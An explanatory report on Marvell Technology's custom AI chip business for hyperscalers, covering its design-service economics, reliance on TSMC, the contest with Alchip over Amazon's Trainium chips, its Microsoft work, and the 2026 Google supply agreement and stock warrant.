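# Marvell's custom AI chip business for cloud companies

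## What Marvell does in a custom chip project, and what it needs from TSMC

Marvell Technology is an American semiconductor company that designs chips for data centers and owns no factories. Part of its business is custom work for hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large cloud data centers. These customers want their own AI chips, and Marvell helps them turn a design into a working chip. A chip made for only one customer is called an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC). Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does most of the manufacturing. Custom AI processors brought Marvell about $1.5 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended on January 31, 2026, according to The Next Platform's *Custom Compute Engine Biz Growing More Than Marvell Ever Hoped*. That is roughly a quarter of its data center revenue.

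Hyperscalers buy AI processors from Nvidia in enormous numbers, but those chips have to suit every buyer, and the price includes Nvidia's profit. With a custom chip, a company that runs a few kinds of workload on hundreds of thousands of processors can leave out whatever those workloads don't need and pay something closer to the cost of manufacture. Many hyperscalers lack the expertise "to get those designs across the finish line," according to The Next Platform's *Marvell Is Saved By The AI Boom, But Every Deal Is Tough*, and Marvell sells that expertise. But Marvell warns in the risk factors of its latest annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), that large customers may start making their own chips to secure supply and cut costs, and that it could lose business as a result.

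Marvell came to this work fairly late. When Matt Murphy became chief executive in 2016, it sold mainly storage, networking and consumer chips. Marvell puts its data center revenue at about $200 million when it began shifting toward that market and at more than $6 billion in fiscal 2026, around three-quarters of its total. Two purchases gave it much of what the custom business now uses. The first was Avera, formerly IBM's custom-chip design group. GlobalFoundries, a contract manufacturer, had taken over the group along with IBM's factories, and Marvell completed its purchase of Avera in November 2019. (The annual report puts the purchase in fiscal 2021, but that month falls in fiscal 2020.) Avera's engineers were used to building chips to other companies' specifications. Marvell's product page, *Custom ASICs*, credits its custom team with more than two thousand chips in 25 years, a count that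 presumably includes many made under Avera's earlier owners.

Marvell completed its second purchase, Inphi, in April 2021 for about $10 billion. Inphi made chips that send data through optical fiber at very high speed, and AI systems need many of them. At its investor day that October, Marvell presented chips designed for individual cloud customers as one of its main sources of future growth. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, cites a press report that Amazon Web Services placed its first custom chip order with Marvell in 2021.

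### From architecture to finished chip

The division of labor differs between projects, and customers rarely publish it. For an AI processor the usual order of events is as follows.

In front-end design, the first step, the customer's architects decide how many computing units the chip will have, how much memory it needs and how it will connect to neighboring chips. Their engineers then write the logic in a hardware description language and simulate it. Hyperscalers tend to keep this step because they know their own models and software better than any supplier can. The design partner advises on what will fit within the available area and power, and the factory supplies the rules of its manufacturing process. Sometimes the partner gets involved earlier. Murphy told analysts on a May 2025 earnings call, quoted by The Next Platform, that Marvell's architecture team was helping its lead customer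 define a chip two generations ahead of the one then in production.

The customer's logic covers only part of the chip. The rest is ready-made circuits that the customer licenses, which are much of the reason to hire Marvell. The most important is the SerDes, or serializer/deserializer. Data travels inside a die (a single piece of silicon) over thousands of parallel wires, but there is room for far fewer connections to the outside. A SerDes therefore converts the parallel data into one very fast stream, sends it, and converts it back at the far end. Much of the circuit is analog. Engineers have to redesign it for each new generation of manufacturing process, and cautious customers want to see it working on a test chip before they commit.

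Big AI processors also need die-to-die links. A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once, so designers split a large processor into several dies and join them with dense, very short connections. Marvell offers a link of this type that carries 240 terabits per second, along with SerDes running at 112 gigabits per second and ready-made subsystems built around Arm processors. The supplier has to renew this catalogue constantly. Marvell announced its first circuits for TSMC's 2-nanometer process in March 2025, as TrendForce noted, and by October 2026 it was promoting 2-nanometer SerDes for optical links, which Albertson (2026), in *AI architectures advance as Marvell powers data centers*, describes as a leap over process generations. (Labels such as "3-nanometer" name successive generations of factory process. The smaller the number, the newer the process.)

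The next step is back-end design, the core of the partner's work. Marvell's engineers turn the logic into a physical layout. They place billions of transistors, route the wires between them, and repeatedly check that signals arrive on time and that no part of the chip overheats or runs short of current. Software does the first pass, which engineers then spend months correcting. Occasionally a problem can't be fixed in the layout, and the customer has to change its logic.

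Package design overlaps with this. An AI processor is of little use unless its memory sits millimeters away. TSMC's CoWoS packaging methods make this possible by mounting the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin wiring layer that connects them. The customer chooses the amount of memory and sets the power limit. The design partner typically lays out the interposer and the substrate beneath it, memory makers such as SK Hynix supply the stacks, and TSMC or a packaging subcontractor assembles the package. Packaging mistakes can do as much harm as mistakes in the processor itself, and Amazon's Trainium2 reportedly ran into trouble with its packaging.

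At tape-out, the partner sends the finished layout to the factory, which makes a set of masks and then the first wafers. Fixing an error after this point takes months. Engineers call the first version of the silicon A0. On the same May 2025 call, Murphy told analysts that the lead customer's program had reached "volume production with A0 silicon," meaning the first version was good enough to sell.

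After that, the partner orders wafers, books packaging and testing, discards the faulty parts and ships the good ones. In its annual report, Marvell describes an "ASIC model" in which it combines intellectual property, a design team, fabrication and packaging "to deliver a tested, yielded product to customers." Some dies on every wafer fail, and a company that has promised working, or "yielded," chips normally has to deal with the failures. Six months to three years can pass between a customer's selection of a Marvell product and the first commercial shipment.

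A hyperscaler could in principle take over more of these steps, and some have hired engineers to do so. Marvell warns in its filing that AI-driven design tools may let cloud companies build custom chips in-house with less outside help. Back-end design looks the most exposed because so much of it already depends on software. Proven SerDes circuits and reserved factory capacity would be harder to replace with such tools.

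### Design fees and chip sales

The partner earns money from a custom project in two ways. First, the customer pays design fees, known as non-recurring engineering (NRE), for the one-time work as the project reaches agreed milestones. Sales of finished chips begin later and continue as long as the customer orders that generation. Some customers want only the design work and buy the chips directly from the factory.

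The choice between these arrangements greatly affects the partner's accounts. In a hypothetical example, a cloud company needs 100,000 chips and pays a design fee of $60 million for work that costs the partner $30 million. A design-only partner does no more than this work, while a full-service partner also buys the finished chips from its manufacturing suppliers at $3,000 each and resells them to the customer at $4,000.

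| Invented example | Full-service partner | Design-only partner |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $460 million | $60 million |
| Cost | $330 million | $30 million |
| Gross profit | $130 million | $30 million |
| Gross margin | 28% | 50% |

The full-service partner books nearly eight times the revenue for the same engineering. It earns about four times the profit, but its margin is much lower because most of the revenue goes to the factory. This is why Marvell cautions investors that its ASIC model "tends to have a lower gross margin" than its other business. Growth in custom chips can raise the company's profit and lower its margin in the same quarter.

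The full-service partner also takes on the risk of unsold chips, which the design-only partner avoids. Suppose it has already bought all 100,000 chips and the customer then takes only half. Revenue falls to $260 million while costs stay at $330 million, so an otherwise profitable project loses $70 million. The supplier of a standard chip could look for another buyer, but Marvell says in the same filing that a custom chip may have no other customers. Most of Marvell's sales are through purchase orders, which some customers have cancelled or deferred at short notice with little penalty. Contracts can shift part of this risk back to the customer, but the terms of Marvell's agreements with hyperscalers are mostly not public.

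Marvell's accounting complicates comparisons with other companies. According to Quartr's *Marvell Technology (MRVL) Investor Update summary*, Marvell shares design costs with its customers and records their contribution as a reduction in operating expenses. If so, its custom revenue would come almost entirely from chip sales, with very little from design fees. Under this accounting, the full-service partner in the example would report $400 million of revenue at a margin of 25 percent.

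It is also unclear who would buy the wafers in new deals. The Next Web (2026), relaying a report from The Information that Google was in talks with Marvell, described Marvell's part as a "design-services role," like the one MediaTek had on an earlier Google chip. Readers could infer very little about Marvell's revenue from the reported number of chips without knowing who was buying the wafers.

### XPU and XPU attach

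Marvell divides its custom chips into two groups. It calls the main computing chip in a customer's AI server an XPU, and the custom chips that work beside it XPU attach. Its examples of attach chips include co-processors, memory controllers, retimers (which clean up electrical signals as they pass between boards) and the components of optical links built into a package. Converge Digest reported that Murphy presented attach chips as a new and fast-growing category at the company's investor event in June 2025, where the examples included network interface controllers, power management chips and memory expanders.

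An attach chip usually sells for much less than an XPU, but one server can hold several kinds, and the customer can award each one separately. Suppliers call each position a socket and typically win or lose it for one generation at a time. A company that loses the main processor may therefore still supply other chips for the same machine. Attach chips also make it easier for a supplier to spread its risk. In April 2026, The Next Web's *Google is building a four-partner chip supply chain to challenge Nvidia* credited Marvell with 18 design wins at cloud providers, far more than the number of large XPU programs available.

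Marvell decides which products count as "attach" chips and which as main computing chips, and its line between them has shifted. Its filing on the 2026 agreement with Google, quoted by LaPedus, lists "AI inference accelerators" among the programs that "attach to the TPU ecosystem" (the TPU is Google's in-house AI processor). An accelerator that runs AI models would count as a main computing chip under most definitions, including the one Marvell gave investors a year earlier. Figures for "attach" revenue may therefore include some main computing chips.

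### Wafers, packaging and Taiwan

Marvell relies on outside factories to make its custom chips. "Most of our products are manufactured by third-party foundries located in Taiwan," it writes in its risk factors. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC makes the advanced chips that hyperscalers order. Marvell names TSMC as the source of its 3-nanometer process, and its 2-nanometer circuits also use a TSMC process.

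Marvell says its products are typically designed for "a specific process at only one of these foundries." A layout drawn for TSMC's 3-nanometer process will not work at Samsung or Intel. Moving it would require repeating most of the back-end design and having SerDes and die-to-die circuits already proven on the new process. That could easily take longer than the chip's useful life. An earthquake, a drought or a political crisis in Taiwan would therefore stop shipments of chips that nobody could quickly make elsewhere. Marvell lists all of these dangers and adds that it does not expect new American foundries to be available for certain advanced technologies "any time soon, if ever."

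Marvell has to compete for manufacturing capacity even in normal times. With some exceptions, its suppliers don't have to provide any particular quantity or price beyond what is in a purchase order, and most can cut deliveries at short notice in favor of other companies. Marvell acknowledges that larger and better financed customers may persuade its foundries to do this. It also has to compete for CoWoS packaging capacity, and a finished processor die sits in inventory until it can be packaged.

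To secure supply, Marvell usually places firm orders up to 26 weeks before delivery and may extend supply commitments to 52 weeks, occasionally before its own customer has placed a binding order. The *Commitments and Contingencies* note in the same annual report lists $2.67 billion in purchase commitments to foundries and packaging and test companies that Marvell could not freely cancel as of January 31, 2026, including $1.87 billion for fiscal 2027. Marvell can cancel an outstanding order, but it must pay the costs incurred so far and may temporarily lose its priority for reserved capacity.

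The same note covers long-term reservations of 4 to 10 years, which account for at least $458 million of the total, or about a sixth. So at the start of 2026, Marvell's binding commitments fell mostly within the coming year, and the share of capacity it had secured beyond that was modest for a company expecting to grow fast. It seems to have changed course since. In June 2026, its chief operating officer, Chris Koopmans, told Nikkei Asia that the company had committed $1 billion in prepayments and was giving suppliers five-year demand forecasts, according to MT Newswires' *Marvell Technology Plans to Use Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing's A14 Process*. In January, the fees and deposits still payable under the reservation agreements were only $23 million. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is wide enough to suggest a real increase.

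In May 2025, Murphy said of the successor to the lead customer's current chip, "we have now secured 3 nanometer wafer and advanced packaging capacity." Production was to start in calendar 2026, so Marvell had arranged its supply at least seven months ahead. Murphy did not name the customer, but The Next Platform identified it as Amazon and the new chip as Trainium3. Investors took the remark as reassurance that Marvell still had the program, and it is reasonable evidence that the company expected to build something in volume. It does not show how much of the customer's demand that capacity would serve, and on the same call Murphy acknowledged that hyperscalers might use a second supplier.

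### Could other factories take the work?

One reported alternative to TSMC is Intel, which has been trying to build a foundry business. On June 3, 2026, Saleem wrote in *Marvell Scores Another Win After NVIDIA CEO’s Trillion-Dollar Praise* that Google had asked Marvell to design a custom networking chip for its TPUs. Intel was likely to make the chip on 18A or 18AP, two versions of its most advanced process, with volume production by the end of 2027. The article attributed the choice of Intel to a shortage of advanced capacity at TSMC.

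The sourcing is thin. Saleem relies on a research firm, Funda AI, as relayed by a tipster who posts as Jukan. Intel's role is presented as fact in the headline but only as "likely" in the body of the article. The report remains unconfirmed, with no public statement from Marvell, Google or Intel to support it. Intel did sign a multi-year deal with Google in April 2026, but The Next Web describes it as covering Intel's own Xeon processors and custom infrastructure chips, so it isn't evidence that Intel will manufacture a Marvell design.

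If the report is right, the chip would be an attach product, one program among many, with no meaningful volume before 2028. Its main value to Marvell would be practice, because the company would have to get its own circuits working on an Intel process and could reuse them in later projects. In a small sign of interest in Intel's packaging, Marvell's annual report lists EMIB, Intel's method of joining dies, alongside TSMC's CoWoS among the techniques it draws on for complex custom chips. EMIB could in principle relieve a shortage of CoWoS capacity even for dies that TSMC makes, though the wafers would still come from Taiwan.

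GlobalFoundries, Avera's former owner, matters less to Marvell's custom AI chips than the headlines suggest, because it stopped trying to make the smallest transistors in 2018 and has no process on which a hyperscaler would build a new AI processor. Its expanded agreement with Marvell, which TechSpot's *GlobalFoundries and Marvell are scaling up silicon photonics efforts* (2026) reported in September, centers on silicon germanium. This material suits the fast analog parts of optical links, so the agreement helps Marvell's connectivity business.

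Marvell, however, is planning its chips for the end of the decade around TSMC. Koopmans told Nikkei Asia that the company would keep using TSMC's technology for as long as TSMC leads the industry, and that it had begun working with the foundry on A14, a 1.4-nanometer process due to enter production in 2028. TrendForce's *Marvell Says It Is in Talks with TSMC on A14*, which draws on the same interview, describes this work only as discussions.

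## Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia: what Marvell won and lost

Amazon designs its AI chips at Annapurna Labs, an Israeli company it bought in 2015. Annapurna does the front-end design and hires outside firms for much of the physical work. Its first AI chip, Inferentia, was for running trained models. Trainium was originally for training models, and Amazon now uses it for both. Amazon rarely says which firm worked on which chip, so most of the attributions below come from analysts and the trade press.

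| Chip | Available from | Outside firm reported for back-end design | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferentia | 2019 | Not established | No firm evidence of a part for Marvell |
| Trainium | 2022 | Marvell | One trade publication, and the dates fit badly |
| Trainium2 | 2024 | Marvell, with packaging help from Alchip | Good: analysts and trade press agree, and Marvell's remarks fit |
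| Trainium3 | December 2025 | Alchip | Good for Alchip's leading role; analysts dispute whether Marvell has a share |
| Trainium4 | Second half of 2027 (planned) | Alchip | Two analyst firms, before launch |

It is unclear whether Marvell had any part in Inferentia. Amazon was already renting out servers with the first version in 2019, and the press report that TrendForce cites dates Marvell's first custom order from Amazon to 2021 but doesn't name the chip. The order could have been for a later Inferentia, Trainium2 or something other than an AI processor.

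The same date casts doubt on Marvell's role in the first Trainium. The Next Platform lists that chip among Marvell's projects, but Amazon announced it in December 2020, before the reported first order. The 2021 date may be wrong, or Marvell may have joined late to help with production, but the attribution is weak in either case.

*AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025), from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, states flatly that Marvell designed Trainium2. Murphy's 2025 remarks about a lead customer in volume production fit Trainium2's schedule. In late 2025 TrendForce counted nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips in the system on which the AI company Anthropic runs its Claude models, with more than a million expected by the end of that year.

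### The 2024 supply agreement

In December 2024 Marvell and Amazon Web Services announced a five-year supply agreement. It covers much more than processors, although many investors read it as a promise of future Trainium work. Marvell's announcement lists "custom AI products" first and then several kinds of standard chip: signal processors for optical links and for powered copper cables, retimers, optical modules that connect separate data centers, and Ethernet switch chips. Marvell also agreed to run some of its own chip-design software on Amazon's cloud.

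"Custom AI products" could mean a main processor, an attach chip or both, and the phrase doesn't commit Amazon to using Marvell for any particular generation of Trainium. Marvell could lose every contract to work on the main processor during the five years and still sell a good deal under the agreement, because Amazon's servers need many other parts. Patel and colleagues describe a 64-chip Trainium2 server that joins four groups of 16 processors with powered copper cables, but they don't identify Marvell as the supplier of the chips inside those cables.

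### How Alchip won Trainium3

Alchip Technologies is a Taiwanese company that does back-end and package design for other firms' chips. According to Patel and colleagues, Amazon held a design contest for Trainium3 between Alchip and Marvell, and Alchip won. They say Marvell lost because of its work on Trainium2, which took far too long to develop, and because it had trouble designing that chip's interposer.

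Many AI processors sit on a silicon interposer. For Trainium2, Amazon used a cheaper kind, CoWoS-R, in which six layers of copper wiring run through a thin organic film. The film tolerates mechanical stress better than silicon but has less room for fast connections. Designers compensate by embedding thousands of tiny silicon components that steady the power supply and allow finer wiring where the chip most needs it. Each package holds two of these assemblies, and their processor dies communicate through the substrate underneath. Marvell could not get the interposer right by itself, and Alchip "had to step in to help deliver something workable." If that is accurate, Amazon saw Alchip fix Marvell's work before choosing between the two companies.

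Murphy's claim that the program reached volume production with its first silicon is consistent with this. The claim is about the processor die, which can work the first time even if it arrives late and its package needs fixing.

Marvell also proposed a design change for Trainium3. Trainium2 has its input and output circuits on the same die as the computing units, and Marvell wanted to move them to a chiplet, a small separate die in the same package. This was a reasonable idea because analog circuits gain little from a newer manufacturing process, so a designer can leave them on an older one, reuse them later and free space on the expensive computing die. But it requires an extra die-to-die link and a more complicated package, which may have been hard to sell to Amazon after its recent packaging problem. Alchip's version kept everything on one die and used the same package layout as Trainium2.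 SemiAnalysis attributes Marvell's loss to execution, however, and it isn't clear how much the chiplet itself counted against the company.

Alchip won less than it seemed to, because Trainium3 has two versions with separate tape-outs. Alchip owns the masks for one, code-named Anita, and buys its components from TSMC. Annapurna owns the masks for the other, Mariana, and buys the components itself. Patel and colleagues write that Alchip did a similar amount of design work on both but should earn less revenue from Mariana, which accounts for most of the volume.

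Alchip is a full-service partner on Anita and books the whole price of each chip, but on Mariana it collects only fees. If Amazon ordered one million chips at a hypothetical $4,000 each, 300,000 of them Anita and the rest Mariana, Alchip would record $1.2 billion in chip sales. A company that supplied all one million would record $4 billion. No design partner would record the remaining $2.8 billion, so Marvell's lost sales and Alchip's gains need not match.

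### Marvell's account

Marvell has never accepted that it lost its place. When Murphy announced the 3-nanometer capacity in May 2025, he also said the company was "fully engaged with this customer on the follow-on generation." After the December 2, 2025 earnings call, Futurum's *Marvell Q3 FY 2026 Posts Record Revenue, Higher Data Center Outlook* reported that Marvell had purchase orders for its lead 3-nanometer XPU through the following year. Marvell also forecast a smooth transition to the next generation.

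A few days later Cody Acree, an analyst at Benchmark, withdrew his recommendation to buy the shares. After talking to industry insiders in Silicon Valley, he wrote that he had "a high degree of conviction" that Alchip had won both Trainium3 and Trainium4, Barchart reported. Murphy went on CNBC to deny that Marvell had lost any orders. Harlan Sur of JPMorgan took Marvell's side. According to Stock News' *JPMorgan Reiterates "Overweight" Rating on Marvell (MRVL.US)* (2025), Marvell's managers had said in a private briefing that orders for Trainium3 were secure for all of 2026. This account is secondhand, but it is more specific than Marvell's public statements, which don't name the customer or the chip.

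The conflict is partly about wording. A supplier that loses a design contest has not lost an order, since the customer never placed one, so Murphy's denial would be literally true even if Alchip had won everything. The purchase orders are harder to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's account. Marvell said they were for a 3-nanometer XPU for its lead customer, and it is unclear what that chip could be if SemiAnalysis is right.

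Acree attributed Marvell's forecast for Amazon mainly to continuing sales of Trainium2 and work for Kuiper, Amazon's satellite internet project, according to GuruFocus' *Marvell Stock Faces Heavy Sell-Off After Benchmark Flags Amazon Design Loss*. That could explain steady revenue but not the orders, because Trainium2 uses a 5-nanometer process. A 3-nanometer remake of Trainium2 would fit what Marvell said, but that is speculation.

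Marvell might instead be a second source for Trainium3. TrendForce described the chip as a joint development with Alchip and Marvell, and Murphy had acknowledged that customers buying in such volumes might want two suppliers. But neither of the two versions SemiAnalysis described has an obvious place for Marvell. Alchip buys the components for Anita and Annapurna buys them for Mariana, whereas Marvell said it had secured wafers and packaging capacity of its own. If Marvell is a second source, either there is a third version or SemiAnalysis missed Marvell's role in one of the other two.

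The dates slightly support the idea of a separate version. Amazon had installed Trainium3 in a few data centers by December 2, 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Rushes Out Latest AI Chip to Take On Nvidia, Google* (2025), while Marvell didn't expect its 3-nanometer production to begin until 2026. Marvell's chip could be a later variant, or Marvell could be leaving early batches out of what it counts as production.

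Attach chips are the easiest way for Marvell to keep selling to Amazon after losing the processor. On the December call, Marvell reported more than 15 attach wins across its customers. Five were for chips using CXL, a standard for connecting extra memory to a processor, at two large American hyperscalers that Marvell didn't name. Custom network cards, its other main attach product, look harder to sell to Amazon, which already designs its own networking hardware, called Nitro. Marvell also announced a new win for an input-output chiplet inside an XPU, and said such parts opened up sockets "otherwise not available to us as full XPUs." The chiplet is similar to the piece Marvell had wanted to split off from Trainium3, but the win came after June 2025, so it can't be the chip for which Murphy had already secured capacity in May.

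The two accounts can both be true only if Marvell had a 3-nanometer processor at Amazon that SemiAnalysis did not describe. That is possible, and the purchase orders are a reason to take it seriously, since executives who invent orders on an earnings call risk prosecution. The evidence that Alchip led the main Trainium3 design is stronger. SemiAnalysis gives code names, says who owned the masks and provides a technical description of the losing bid. Benchmark reached the same conclusion from its own conversations, though the two firms may share sources. Marvell most likely lost the lead role and kept a smaller part of the work.

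### Trainium4 and the 2026 conference

Amazon's annual conference in December 2026 did not settle the argument. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference and introduces advances across infra* (Dotson, 2026) reports on a series of new chips but does not mention an outside design firm for any of them.

The main surprise was Trainium3SR, a system that pairs Trainium3 with a second processor built around very fast on-chip memory. Trainium3 processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of computation. The new chip then generates the answer token by token, at a speed limited mostly by how quickly it can fetch data from memory. Amazon's Ergo model produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the pair. For design firms, the new chip is one more potential contract in a Trainium system, and Amazon added it mid-generation. Marvell and Alchip would both be plausible candidates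 for such work, but that is no evidence that either has it.

Amazon plans to launch Trainium4 in the second half of 2027. EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026) lists targets of ten times Trainium3's computing performance, five times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory capacity. A year earlier, Patel and colleagues expected two versions, one using the open UALink standard to connect processors and the other using Nvidia's NVLink. They named Alchip as the back-end design leader on both, but expected several design houses to take part, so Marvell could still have a supporting role. Marvell's early help in defining this generation, which Murphy mentioned in May 2025, doesn't entitle it to build the chip.

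Marvell may have a better opportunity in the network that connects the processors. According to SemiAnalysis, Amazon intended to move Trainium3 servers from PCIe switches to larger UALink switches during the chip's life. Marvell planned to have UALink switches in volume production in fiscal 2028. Neither company has publicly connected the two plans.

### Microsoft's Maia

The evidence about Microsoft is thinner. In December 2024, Bloomberg Intelligence's *Marvell's AI Momentum Bolstered by Design Wins, New Contracts*, a research note that Marvell posted on its website, named Microsoft as a customer with design wins but didn't specify a chip. In May 2025, Murphy said that an AI processor for a second American hyperscaler "continues to progress well" and that early work on its successor was under way. The Next Platform wrote that the customer was widely believed to be Microsoft and the chip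 to be Maia 100, and guessed that the successor would be called Maia 200.

Those labels are probably wrong by at least a generation. Microsoft unveiled Maia 100 in November 2023, so it would have been odd for Marvell to describe it 18 months later as a next-generation chip still in progress. Maia 200 doesn't fit well either. Microsoft was already using that chip when it announced it in January 2026, but according to Futurum, Marvell expected its second major XPU customer to contribute mainly in fiscal 2028, which starts around February 2027. If the customer is Microsoft, Marvell's main project is more likely a later version of Maia.

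Taiwanese press reports also name Global Unichip, a design-services company whose largest shareholder is TSMC, as the back-end partner for Maia chips. If the reports are right, Microsoft was already dividing the work among suppliers before Broadcom became involved. Barchart describes Marvell as co-designer of the Maia line, but that may be true of only some versions.

In early December 2025 the press reported that Microsoft was talking to Broadcom, the largest designer of custom AI chips, about a future accelerator for running large language models in its data centers. A deal could displace Marvell. Murphy's denial on CNBC covered these reports as well as the ones about Amazon, and Sur also said that "not a single customer order has been lost." Neither statement rules out the talks, because Microsoft could keep every existing order with Marvell and still choose Broadcom for the next generation.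 A customer also has good reason to invite a second bid even when it plans to stay with its current supplier.

At the end of 2026, the period in which Marvell expected most of this revenue has not begun, so investors can't yet check its forecast for the second customer against sales. They also have less information than they do for Amazon, where an outside analyst has published a detailed account of who did what.

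### How a partner loses a socket

Amazon could replace Marvell because it owned the design. Its chip unit, Annapurna, writes the logic and can give it to whichever firm makes the best offer for the next generation. Annapurna also licensed Trainium3's PCIe SerDes directly from Synopsys, a supplier of design software and ready-made circuits. Once a customer can get an adequate SerDes elsewhere, a firm without Marvell's catalogue can compete on speed and price. Patel and colleagues think Trainium3 may have kept some of Marvell's interface circuits from Trainium2, but not enough to be worth much.

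The best time for a customer to switch design partners is before a new chip generation. Switching after layout has begun would mean repeating months of work, and switching after tape-out would mean a new set of masks. A move to a new manufacturing process requires a new layout anyway, so the incumbent's head start shrinks, though it still knows the customer's engineers and the faults of the last chip. At Amazon, Alchip had also gained some of that knowledge by working on the Trainium2 package.

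Amazon also prefers to have alternatives. TrendForce noted that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said the company never relied on one vendor for a major technology, and SemiAnalysis expected Amazon to use three kinds of switch over Trainium3's life. Making design partners compete also keeps prices down. SemiAnalysis estimates that Trainium projects are much less profitable for design partners than custom deals are for Broadcom, because Annapurna bargains hard over cost.

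That pressure may grow. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Annapurna became a separate organization with its own profit and loss account in December 2025, and that Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027. Outside sales could mean larger orders for whoever supplies the chips, but they also give Annapurna a more direct interest in reducing suppliers' margins. Annapurna has already taken over the buying for Mariana. Physical design would be much harder to bring in-house, because Annapurna would need a large team of layout engineers and enough new chips to keep them busy between tape-outs.

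## The Google agreement and the competition with Broadcom

Google has been designing its TPUs (tensor processing units) for more than a decade, with Broadcom as its main outside partner. On August 19, 2026, Marvell disclosed that it would supply chips for the same systems. Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a commercial agreement that Marvell and Google signed on July 29 and a warrant that Marvell issued to Google on August 18. The warrant lets Google buy Marvell shares at a fixed price. Neither company issued a press release, so most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from a few paragraphs of legal text.

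### Which chips Marvell will develop

The agreement covers five kinds of custom chip. Storage controllers, network interface controllers and memory interface controllers are attach chips, which move data to and from the processor. The AI inference accelerators are main processors, although Marvell labels them "attach".

Near-memory compute is harder to classify. Tech Wire Asia's *Google expands Marvell partnership for custom AI chips* (2026) describes it as doing some processing close to the memory so that less data has to travel. Such a chip performs calculations, but it takes over only part of the main processor's work. Marvell counts co-processors as attach chips, so this chip probably belongs in that category.

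As at Amazon, memory speed limits how fast Google's chips can generate text. In Futurum's *Marvell Attaches Across Google's TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B*, the analyst Brendan Burke argues that Google chose Marvell because it already had products for this problem, including memory expanders, near-memory accelerators and a controller for fast solid-state drives. He finds that these products match Google's list almost item for item. His argument is plausible, but the five categories are so broad that many other companies' products would match them too.

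The inference accelerator could be worth the most. According to press reports in the spring, Google was discussing two chips with Marvell, a TPU for inference and a memory processing unit to work beside existing TPUs. Rallies' *Google Negotiates Two AI Chips With Marvell to Expand TPU Production* gave the following year as the target for finishing the memory chip's design. Burke also mentions Frozen v2, a reported Google project to build the architecture of its Gemini model directly into a chip, with deployment planned for 2028. He thinks Marvell would suit the job, but he is guessing. The network category is consistent with the June report that Google had asked Marvell for a networking chip, but it doesn't support the claim that Intel would make it.

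### How the warrant works

The warrant lets Google buy up to 58,970,907 Marvell shares at $206.58 each. Buying all of them would cost Google $12.18 billion, which BNN Bloomberg's *Marvell gives Google option to buy US$12.2 billion stake* (2026) rounds in its headline. Google's profit would depend on the shares' market price at the time. The purchase would increase Marvell's share count by roughly 6.6 percent.

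Google can buy shares only once its right to do so takes effect, or "vests," which happens in two ways. The right to buy 1,360,867 shares vests in quarterly installments over the first year, whether or not Google orders anything. The other 57,610,040 shares vest in 240 equal parts, one for each $500 million of revenue that Marvell receives for the custom products. Multiplying 240 by $500 million gives the $120 billion in the headlines, a total that Marvell doesn't state in the filing.

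Purchases count from the third quarter of fiscal 2027, which began in August 2026, to the end of fiscal 2033. Orders that other companies place on Google's behalf also count, which presumably covers the firms that assemble its servers. Google can use its vested rights until August 18, 2033, about six and a half months after that period ends. It can then sell the shares, within limits on trading volume, but it can't transfer the warrant to an outside company without Marvell's consent.

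Each of the 240 parts that Google earns by spending covers about 240,042 shares. Dividing the whole warrant by 240 gives about 245,700, which is too high because it includes the shares that vest with time. If Marvell's shares traded at $300, Google could buy each one for $206.58 and sell it for a $93.42 profit. One part would then be worth $22.4 million. Google would have spent $500 million to earn it, so the effect resembles a 4.5 percent discount on the chips.

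| Marvell's share price | Google's gain on one part | Share of the $500 million spent | Gain on all 240 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $143.90 (December 2, 2026) | None | 0% | None |
| $230 | $5.6 million | 1.1% | $1.3 billion |
| $300 | $22.4 million | 4.5% | $5.4 billion |
| $329.88 (June 2026 high) | $29.6 million | 5.9% | $7.1 billion |

The first row uses Marvell's share price on the morning after its latest results, as reported in *Marvell Falls 6% Despite Raised Outlook as Jefferies Cuts Price Target* (Moadel, 2026). Google would lose money by using the warrant at that price. It has until 2033 to wait for a higher price, so the warrant is still worth something, but it is a much weaker reason to buy chips than it was in August. Burke points out that large orders from Google could also lift Marvell's shares, which would increase Google's discount.

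### The effect on Marvell's revenue

American accounting rules generally treat a warrant given to a customer as a discount. Unless the supplier gets a separate good or service in return, it has to subtract the warrant's value from the revenue it reports on the sales. It estimates that value on the grant date with an option-pricing model and spreads the deduction over the purchases that earn the shares.

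Marvell did not give an estimate in its August filing. If the right to buy one share was worth $100 on the grant date, each part would be worth $24 million, and Marvell would report $476 million of revenue for $500 million of chips. The cost of supplying the chips would not change, so if it was $375 million, the deduction would reduce the gross margin from 25 percent to about 21 percent.

Later changes in Marvell's share price don't normally affect the deduction. Marvell would subtract the same $24 million whether its shares were at $143.90, where Google gains nothing by exercising the warrant, or at $300. The reported cost of the warrant can therefore differ considerably from the benefit to Google.

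### Why $120 billion is a ceiling

In the filing, Marvell describes Google's purchases as "discretionary," and Futurum notes that the company disclosed no minimum volume or exclusivity. If Google buys only $5 billion of chips, ten parts vest and the other 230 do not. So TIKR's *Marvell Gave Google a $12 Billion Stock Warrant* overstates the deal by calling it a "formal, multi-year commitment" from Google.

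To reach the $120 billion ceiling, Google would have to buy about $18.5 billion a year from Marvell for six and a half years. Marvell's revenue from all customers was $3.16 billion in the quarter it reported on December 1, an annual rate of $12.6 billion, so Google alone would have to spend almost 50% more than all of Marvell's customers combined spend now. According to Burke, the companies set the ceiling high so that Google wouldn't run out of shares to earn while the relationship lasted. Marvell values its whole pipeline of possible custom projects at roughly $75 billion, and Burke infers from the higher ceiling that the companies are contemplating something larger than the rest of the pipeline combined. But if they set the ceiling so that Google wouldn't reach it, it is poor evidence of how much they expect Google to buy.

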